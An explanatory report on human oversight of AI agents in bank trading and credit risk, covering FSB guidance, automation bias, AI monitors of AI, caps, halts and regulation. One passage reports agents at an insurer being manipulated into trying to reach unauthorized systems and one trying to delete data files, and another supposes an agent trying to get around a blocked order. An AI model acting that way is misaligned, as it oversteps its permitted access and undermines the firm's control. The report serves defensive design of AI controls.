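The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft treats the kill switch as one of several forms of human oversight. The last column of the table shows how each form applies to the risk systems discussed here.

| Form | What people do | Example for a risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Approve each sale before it begins |
| AI in the loop | Stay in control while AI monitors performance and raises alerts | Investigate a sale that monitoring software has flagged |
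| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Take over when the system reports low confidence |
| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the system has and set its boundaries | Decide which bonds it may sell and how quickly |
| Kill switch | Shut the system down, or return control to people gradually | Stop all sales, then let staff make the decisions |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the system's decisions | Let a borrower challenge the loss of a credit line |

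A firm can use several of these at once. According to the Board, approval of every decision may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. It also gives a person the best chance to stop a bad sale before it starts. An appeal comes after the decision, so it can help a company whose credit line the bank can still restore, but not one that has already failed.

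The Board says that as firms use more agents, it becomes impractical for people to monitor the agents' decisions in real time. Staff may not notice that an agent has departed from the firm's intentions or risk appetite, or may notice too late to intervene. A bank with 1,000 agents that each made 20 decisions a day would need about 208 people, working eight hours a day without a break, to spend five minutes on each decision.

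To reduce the work of reviewing transactions, the draft suggests requiring human approval, or approval by two people, only for those above a certain value. But a system allowed to sell up to $10 million at a time without approval could sell the desk's $142 million in 15 lots. The threshold would have to apply to the total the system sells over a period, not just to each order.

In its final guidance, published in October, the Board says more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The Board also dropped a recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that they do not reason like humans. A manager who checks an agent for the mistakes a junior trader would make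 may therefore miss the ones an agent makes.

### When reviewers stop checking

Human approval protects a bank only if the reviewer would notice a bad decision and refuse it. The Board's draft lists the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among common misconceptions about AI. It warns of automation bias, which means trusting an automated system's output uncritically, but does not estimate how often this causes reviewers to miss errors.

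Reviewers have an incentive to stop checking. If 99% of a system's proposals are sound, a reviewer who approves all of them without reading is right 99% of the time and finishes early. A careful reviewer also approves about 99%, so a manager can't tell from the approval rate which reviewer is checking the proposals.

The Board suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight and investigating reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. A bank could also plant faulty proposals among the real ones and count how many its reviewers catch. However, reviewers who knew about the test might be more careful than usual, and the bank would have to make sure nobody carried out a planted proposal.

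Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Staff at Credit Suisse had seen false alarms from a new model, so they questioned worrying figures about Archegos instead of acting on them. Staff at Knight ignored 97 messages that pointed to the fault, but nobody had told them to treat the messages as warnings, so this was not automation bias.

People may also lose the skills they need to take over. A trader who closes 50 positions a year learns who buys which bonds and how much the market can absorb in an afternoon. If software closes all of them for three years, that knowledge goes out of date, and new staff never acquire it. The bank would need those skills most if the software failed while the market was falling.

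The mechanism is plausible but has little direct evidence in this setting, since no bank is known to have put an AI agent in charge of unwinding its portfolios. Banks could slow the loss by having staff close some positions themselves, or by rehearsing a shutdown. Rehearsals would also show whether traders could reach the market without the software, but they wouldn't fully reproduce a crisis in which buyers had disappeared.

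### Using AI to monitor AI

If people can't watch every decision, another AI system could. The Board's draft says that AI agents may need continuous or AI-based monitoring, sometimes by another agent. The firm and its staff would remain accountable for the result.

A monitor can read every decision and doesn't get bored, but it may have the same blind spots as the agent it watches, especially if both use the same foundation model. The share of decisions that are wrong and escape the monitor is

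uncaught errors = e × [s + (1 − s) × m]

where e is the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, s is the share of those errors that the monitor can't see because it has the same fault, and m is the share of the remaining errors that it misses. Suppose the agent is wrong 1% of the time and the monitor misses 10% of errors it is capable of seeing. If they have no faults in common, one bad decision in 1,000 gets through. If they share half of the agent's faults, the figure rises to 5.5 in 1,000.

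Even if improvements let the monitor catch every error it is capable of detecting, five bad decisions in 1,000 would still get through. Adding more monitors built on the same model wouldn't change that. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion in a more general model, in which detection has a floor that a firm cannot remove by diversifying.

Buying the monitor from a different company may not be enough either. In an experiment by Ross and colleagues, models from different companies were no less likely to trade alike than models from the same company. The experiment did not cover monitoring, so it is only a reason for caution.

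A monitor that works differently from the system it checks is more promising. The Board similarly says that comparing an AI system with another system is most useful for testing when the other one uses different data or methods. For some faults, a simple rule would be enough. According to the SEC, Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. Such a control could detect that millions of orders were leaving when only a few hundred had come in, without identifying the cause. But it couldn't detect that an agent had misunderstood a company's accounts and was selling a reasonable number of bonds for a bad reason.

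The bank also has to decide whether the monitor may halt the agent by itself. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of 20,000 sound decisions a day raises 200 false alarms. Halting the agent for each one could leave the bank with unfinished sales and missing hedges many times a day, while having a person review each one for five minutes would take almost 17 hours of work. A monitor with a simple and reliable test could be allowed to halt the agent itself, while a less certain one could request human approval before the next sale.

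### Harm that nobody can undo

Monitoring and repair may have a more basic limit. Nagaraj and Lee argue that against irreversible harm, detecting an error and reversing it cannot work, and only prevention can. They start from an identity that resembles the one banks use for loan losses:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking an action that would cost each of 20 clients $50,000. The expected harm is $1,000. A firm can reduce it by making the action less likely, recovering some of the money, or catching the fault before it reaches every client. If the harm is irreversible and happens at once, recovery and early detection can't help. Nagaraj and Lee prove that in this case no control other than prevention can bring the average of the worst outcomes within an acceptable limit.

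They extend the argument to agents that run continuously. In that model, the probability of ever suffering an irreversible event depends only on how often such events arise, and every policy for monitoring and intervening while the agents run leaves it unchanged. If the events arise at a constant rate of h per year, the probability of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−hT)

At a rate of 1% a year, the probability of at least one such event over ten years is about 9.5%. A better monitor doesn't lower that probability, but removing the agent's access to half of the actions that could cause such an event might. If that halved the rate, the probability would fall to about 4.9%.

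The result depends on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. If so, and if nobody can undo the harm afterwards, prevention is almost by definition the only option left. For a bank, the important question is therefore which of its risk system's actions fit that assumption.

| Action | Can a person intercept it? | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a purchase | Rarely before it happens | Yes, by lifting the block, though the price may have moved |
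| Selling widely traded bonds | Yes, if the system sells in lots over hours | Yes, by buying them back at a cost |
| Selling a rarely traded loan | Yes, if the sale takes time to negotiate | Only if the new owner will sell |
| Closing a client's swaps after a missed payment | Only before the bank gives notice | Only if the client agrees to new contracts |
| Withdrawing a company's credit line | Yes, if the system has to wait before acting | Only until the company fails |

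Most sales don't fit the assumption well. They can be expensive, but a person can often stop them partway, and the bank can usually buy back something similar. The exception is a sale large enough to bring down the bank or a client. Buying the bonds back doesn't reverse the sales other firms made when the price fell.

If a client fails after losing its credit line, restoring the line won't bring back its staff or customers. But whether a person can intercept the decision depends partly on how the bank designs the system. If the software must wait a day before it withdraws a credit line, someone has time to call the borrower. Nagaraj and Lee's assumption would then no longer hold, provided that person checks the case properly.

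Prevention can also cause irreversible harm by stopping the system from acting when it should. A bank that never let software close a client's positions would avoid wrongful closures but could suffer another loss like Archegos, which was as permanent for Credit Suisse as a wrongful closure is for a client. Nagaraj and Lee's proof concerns harm that an agent causes by acting, so it doesn't show that a bank is safer if the agent does nothing.

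In the earlier example, withdrawing the furniture maker's unused $2 million of credit at once raised the bank's expected loss by $150,000, because it made a default more likely. If the software waits a day for a person to decide and the company borrows the $2 million in the meantime, its chance of default stays at 6% and the expected loss rises by at most 6% × 50% × $2 million, or $60,000, so waiting is better. But if the company already had a 60% chance of default, the day's delay could cost $600,000, and a bank might reasonably let the software withdraw the credit immediately.

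## What should be settled before a system is given authority to act

A bank that lets software immediately withdraw a failing company's credit line has decided in advance to cut off borrowers it may not have met yet. Any firm that gives a system authority to intervene is also deciding in advance, so it has to settle the difficult questions before the system acts.

The six premises hold in some situations and fail in others, which favours giving a system only narrow authority. The Archegos and Knight Capital cases support letting software block trades. Letting it sell without approval is easier to defend when the holding is small and the market is heavily traded. The Silicon Valley Bank case is a reason not to let whoever must meet a limit also change it.

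### Scope

A system's authority should specify which actions it may take, on which instruments, and up to what amount. Permission to "reduce risk in the portfolio" would let it sell a loan that the bank could never buy back. Blocking purchases needs few restrictions because a person can lift a block, but authority to sell should start with assets that trade in large volumes every day.

The firm can work out the amount from the loss it would accept if the system sold by mistake:

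largest daily sale = acceptable loss / (cost of selling and buying back + price rise in between)

Suppose a trading firm owns $400 million of shares in 40 large companies and would accept a loss of $1.5 million from one day of mistaken sales. Selling and buying back costs 0.4%, and the firm allows for a 3% price rise before it discovers the mistake. It could therefore lose 3.4% of the value of the shares it sells, so it could permit sales of about $44 million a day.

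A cap like this also limits how much the system can help. If prices fall steadily by 10% in one day, the firm loses $40 million if it holds everything. Selling $40 million of shares evenly through the day would save it only about $2 million. A system with a cap can correct a breach that lasts for weeks, like the one at Credit Suisse, but the only real protection against a one-day crash is a smaller or better-hedged position beforehand.

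The caps should be enforced outside the agent. A large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter unauthorized systems, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). A prompt telling the agent not to sell more than $40 million is therefore a weak control. A separate, simple program should hold the only connection to the market and reject any order above the cap. The Financial Stability Board recommends in its June draft that firms give agents only the permissions their tasks require, a principle called least privilege.

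### Evidence before authority

A firm can first run the system without authority to act. The system records what it would sell, while staff make the real decisions. Comparing the two sets of decisions shows where they differ, but not always which was right. If staff keep a position that the system would have sold, the firm can see how prices moved next but has to estimate how the sale would have changed them.

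The bigger difficulty is the number of cases. A desk with 20 breaches a year would produce only ten in six months. Ten good decisions in a row sound reassuring, but a system that is wrong a quarter of the time would manage that about once in 18 attempts. The highest error rate p that is still consistent with n correct decisions, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With ten cases, p is 26%. Bringing it down to 1% takes about 300 independent cases, or 15 years at this desk.

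Replays, in which the firm feeds the system recorded prices from an earlier period, can supply more cases. But the recorded prices don't reflect the sales being tested, so a replay that leaves them unchanged underestimates the cost of selling. Suppose the trading firm's system sells $57 million of its shares. At a trading cost of 0.2%, the estimated cost in such a replay is $114,000. If the sale also lowers the shares' prices by 0.2%, the firm loses another $57,000 or so on the shares it is selling and $686,000 on those it keeps. The total is about $860,000, more than seven times the first estimate, though the firm would recover part of it if prices rose again. A replay should also include the lower prices in the volatility estimate, since they could trigger another sale.

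A language model's training data probably covers the crash of March 2020 and the recovery that followed, so an AI agent may do well in a replay of that month by drawing on that data. To guard against this, the firm can disguise names and dates or invent price histories. It should also run each case many times, because an agent that proposes selling $10 million on one run and $90 million on the next is unfit to act alone, even if its average is right.

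The Financial Stability Board prefers firms to decide what counts as acceptable performance before they see the results, though it acknowledges that this may be harder for agents. Its draft describes a large bank that tested a machine-learning model for its trading business against its existing non-AI model. The new model did not consistently perform better, and its training data did not represent the data it would be used on, so the bank postponed it and kept the old one. If the bank had set its standard after seeing the results, it might have chosen one that the new model met.

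### Keeping the limits and the model fixed

The system should be unable to change its limits, the assumptions used to measure risk, or the list of price sources. The people who check it also need some independence from it. The Financial Stability Board suggests that staff who monitor a system in use should not have helped to design it. The risk team inside Credit Suisse's hedge fund business lacked that kind of independence.

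A firm that rents its model from a vendor also has to deal with new versions. The Board warns that a new version can perform worse and that returning to the old one may be difficult or impossible. Certavixx Technologies, a company that responded to the Board's consultation, asked for "event-triggered revalidation when defined changes occur". For a system with authority to sell, that would mean a person has to approve any sales a new version recommends until that version has passed the same replays as the old one.

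That only works if the firm knows about the change. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) says financial firms may lack the bargaining power to get protective terms from AI providers. A firm could partly make up for this by running the same 100 test cases every morning before trading. Changed answers could reveal an unannounced update, but only if the update affected those cases. If the vendor won't promise notice of updates, it is safer to let the agent monitor and recommend while a fixed rule that the firm controls does any automatic selling.

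### A safe halt and a responsible person

The firm should decide in advance what state a halt will leave it in. For the trading firm, a safe halt would cancel unfilled orders, stop all automatic sales and keep blocking purchases that add risk. A named trader with a separate connection to the market would take over. A desk with hedges would also need to keep them in place.

One person should be accountable for the grant of authority, but naming someone achieves little if they can't influence the system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the view that accountability requires knowledge and control at the same time. The accountable person should therefore see the test results, be told about model updates, and be able to narrow or end the grant without asking the desk that profits from it.

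### An illustrative grant

Suppose the trading firm limits its value at risk to $10 million. With daily volatility at 1%, the figure is $9.3 million. The firm's board approves these terms:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Blocking | The system may reject any purchase that would increase risk while the firm is over its limit |
| Selling | It may sell only the 40 listed shares, and only when two independent price sources both show a breach |
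| Amount | It may sell up to $10 million an hour, $40 million a day and $80 million in any five trading days |
| Changing limits | It has no authority to do so |
| Handover to a person | Sales stop after $20 million in a day, or at once if the price sources differ by more than 1% |
| No answer within 30 minutes | Sales resume at $5 million an hour, unless the price sources still disagree |
| Expiry | The grant ends after 90 days, or when the vendor changes the model |

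At 10 a.m., the volatility estimate rises to 1.25% and value at risk reaches $11.65 million. The firm may now hold only about $343 million of shares, so it is $57 million over. The system blocks new purchases, confirms the breach with the second price source and starts selling. By noon it has sold $20 million of shares and, assuming no further price changes, value at risk is down to $11.1 million. The system then stops and calls the risk manager on duty.

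The risk manager can approve the remaining $37 million of sales, hedge with index futures instead, or leave the breach open until a stated time, for example if a public holiday elsewhere has made buyers scarce.

If nobody answers by 12:30, the system resumes selling at a slower pace until the market closes at 4 p.m. By then it has sold $37.5 million in total, and value at risk is about $10.6 million, still slightly over the limit. Resuming sales guards against managers who leave a breach open for months, and the slower pace and daily cap limit the damage from a false alarm. Someone could still reasonably argue that the system should stop all sales if nobody answers. The case is different when the price sources disagree, because the breach itself may not be real.

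If the system made only mistakes for two full days, it would use up its five-day allowance and cost the firm about $2.7 million under the earlier assumptions. Over four weeks, the same caps would let it sell up to $320 million, or 80% of the original holding, which is enough to deal with a slow problem.

The firm should also write down in advance what would change the system's authority. The Financial Stability Board describes thresholds that separate acceptable results from those that need investigation and those that indicate a serious problem. Here, a sale that cost twice as much as forecast could prompt an investigation. A sale based on a false price, or an attempt to get around a blocked order, would end the system's authority to sell that day, though it could still propose sales to staff.

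Expanding the system's authority should take longer than withdrawing it and should require the board's approval. Ninety days without trouble are very little evidence that the system is reliable, since the desk would expect only about five breaches in that time. A better criterion is the number of decisions the system has made, including some in turbulent markets. Even a long good record doesn't reduce the loss from a mistaken sale. If the board raises the daily cap to $80 million, it accepts that one bad day could lose $2.7 million because it believes such days are now rarer.

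### Which conditions have evidence behind them

Real cases support several of the conditions, but hardly any of the exact numbers.

| Condition | What supports it | What is still judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic blocks outside the trading system | Knight's unconnected $2 million limit | Where to set the limit |
| Caps on the size and speed of sales | Price-impact theory and simulations | The dollar amounts |
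| A second price source | The faulty prices at Interactive Brokers and Compound | How much disagreement to tolerate |
| Separate control of limits and assumptions | Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, where people made the changes | Whether software would behave in the same way |
| Parallel running and replays | The bank that postponed its trading model | How many cases are enough |
| Retesting after a vendor's update | Warnings, but no documented trading loss | Almost all of it |
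| A rehearsed halt | Knight's failed repairs | What the safe state should be |
| One accountable person | The confusion over responsibility at Credit Suisse | Whether a named person would have acted |
| Criteria for widening authority | No direct evidence | All of it |

### What the rules require

The guidance that deals most directly with AI agents is voluntary. The Financial Stability Board published the final version on 15 October 2026. It contains 12 practices, which firms can adapt to their size and risks, according to DIGIT. Four cover governance across the firm, including whether its use of AI fits its risk appetite. The other eight cover the management of individual systems, from risk assessment to outside suppliers. The Board strengthened its recommendations on agents after the consultation, partly because financial firms were increasingly interested in using agents, according to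 CNA.

In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expected the June draft of these voluntary practices to influence how supervisors work, because it brings together expectations already emerging among major regulators. A bank that ignored the practices might have to explain itself to its supervisor even though it had broken no law.

IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervisors in May 2026. GFMA quotes IOSCO's plan to focus on industry practices in the "governance, disclosure, and recordkeeping and reporting of AI systems in capital markets". The toolkit places no direct duties on trading firms.

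The binding rules on automated trading are older and cover orders more than judgement. EU rules on algorithmic trading require an investment firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. They apply when a computer sets the terms of an order with little or no human involvement, so they would cover an AI agent placing trades.

The US market access rule, which Knight broke, requires brokers to set credit or capital thresholds in advance and block orders that would exceed them. It applies to orders from an agent as well as from a person. However, it covers trading through exchanges and similar platforms, so a bank that sells corporate bonds directly to a dealer may fall outside it. The rule also leaves the choice of thresholds to the broker.

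In Britain, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named individuals responsible for parts of a financial firm's business. Reed and colleagues quote a warning from a review by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK conduct regulator, that AI may leave nobody able to exercise "meaningful human control". A manager may therefore have to answer for an AI agent's sales that they could not have prevented.

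| Rule or guidance | Does it bind firms? | Does it reach AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board practices | No | Yes, explicitly |
| IOSCO toolkit | No, it is for supervisors | Probably, if they trade in capital markets |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Yes, for investment firms | Yes, if they set the terms of orders |
| US market access rule | Yes, for brokers with market access | Yes, through the orders they send |
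| UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime | Yes | Indirectly, through the managers responsible |

None of these sets a maximum amount that software may sell without approval, so a firm could comply with all of them and still give an agent more authority than its evidence justifies.

### How firm the rules should be

The Financial Stability Board (2026) lists bankers' associations, insurers' groups and AI companies among the respondents to its consultation. Much of the disagreement is over whether firms should choose their own controls or supervisors should require particular ones.

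GFMA brings together three large financial trade associations in Europe, Asia and the United States. It supports the practices but doesn't want supervisors to turn them, or the case studies, into detailed requirements. Firms already have systems for managing model risk, cybersecurity and suppliers, and a second set of rules for AI could duplicate them. International firms also face rules, and even definitions, that differ between countries.

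GFMA asked the Board to avoid wording that would require human oversight in every case. It argues that for low-risk uses, automated alerts and independent testing may be easier to sustain than manual reviews that add little. This argument is reasonable for software that drafts internal reports, but it offers little support for letting a system sell shares unsupervised, because GFMA also says oversight should match the importance of the use.

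GFMA also wants the Board to make clear that replacing an existing process with AI does not automatically make the process riskier. That request is harder to accept here, because when software replaces the person who approves a sale, the firm loses a check, even if the software makes the same decisions on most days. The firm should have to show that something else now provides that check.

Reed and colleagues argue that existing regulation holds people responsible because it assumes they control how the firm carries out its business. That assumption fails for autonomous AI, because people control only the AI's goal. The law also does not make people absolutely responsible for their human agents or machines. Responsibility depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took, so a bank might argue that it could not have foreseen an AI agent's strange decision.

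A narrow grant of authority makes it harder for a firm to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. A trading firm can't foresee which shares its agent will sell or why, but it can foresee that an agent with a $40 million cap might sell $40 million of shares for a bad reason. A regulator could hold the firm responsible for the size of the cap without explaining the agent's reasoning.

Reed and colleagues also consider supervision after the event ineffective for managing these risks and want regulators to take a more active role. Knight agreed to its penalty the year after its losses, too late to prevent them, though the penalty may have made other brokers more careful.

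The two sides are closer on vendors. GFMA complains that AI providers know much more about their models than the firms using them do, and wants the Board to encourage providers to share more information. Reed and colleagues would extend regulation to the companies that build and adapt the models, while leaving the financial firm mainly responsible. Microsoft funded their research and, as an AI supplier, could be subject to such rules.

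Certavixx Technologies also objects that the draft describes controls but not how a board or supervisor could verify that they worked. It warns of "frameworks that are adopted in policy and absent in operation". Credit Suisse's limits on Archegos fitted this description. For important systems, Certavixx wants firms to prepare a structured case for safety before deployment and to keep records that prove each control operated.

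Some conditions hardly depend on a firm's size. A system with authority to sell should not be able to change its own limits, its authority should lapse when its model changes, and someone should be able to halt it safely. Regulators could make these conditions binding and let each firm choose its own numbers and technology, since GFMA is right that one dollar cap can't suit every firm. The case for requiring more is weaker while there is so little experience with agents that trade without approval.

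### What no firm can settle alone

A firm could meet every condition and still not know whether its system will sell at the same time as others. In the replay, selling $57 million of shares lowered prices by 0.2% and cost the firm about $860,000. If four other firms sold the same amount of the same shares at the same time, and the effects added up, prices would fall by 1% and the firm's cost would rise to about $3.8 million. The firm can run the replay with any number of other sellers, but it can't tell how many to expect because its competitors keep their holdings and triggers secret.

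The Financial Stability Board recognises the danger in its draft, according to The Asian Banker. GFMA also lists herding and simultaneous model failures at several firms among possible systemic risks. It says that dependence on a few providers is a systemic problem and that individual firms should not bear the burden of managing it. One bank can't create another AI provider, but it can decide how much its own system may sell, so part of the burden remains with the bank.

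A supervisor could do some of what no single firm can by having each firm report, in confidence, which assets its system may sell, what triggers a sale and how much it may sell in a day. If 50 firms could each sell $40 million of the same shares at the same level of volatility, the supervisor would know that reaching that level might set off $2 billion of automatic sales in a day. It could then ask some of the firms to use different triggers, without having to examine their AI models.

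The total would leave out sales that people ordered and firms in countries that did not share their figures. The list would also be valuable to predatory traders, so the supervisor would have to protect it. None of the rules in the table produces such a total. In the meantime, a cautious firm could set its caps using the replay with five sellers instead of one, though five would be a guess.
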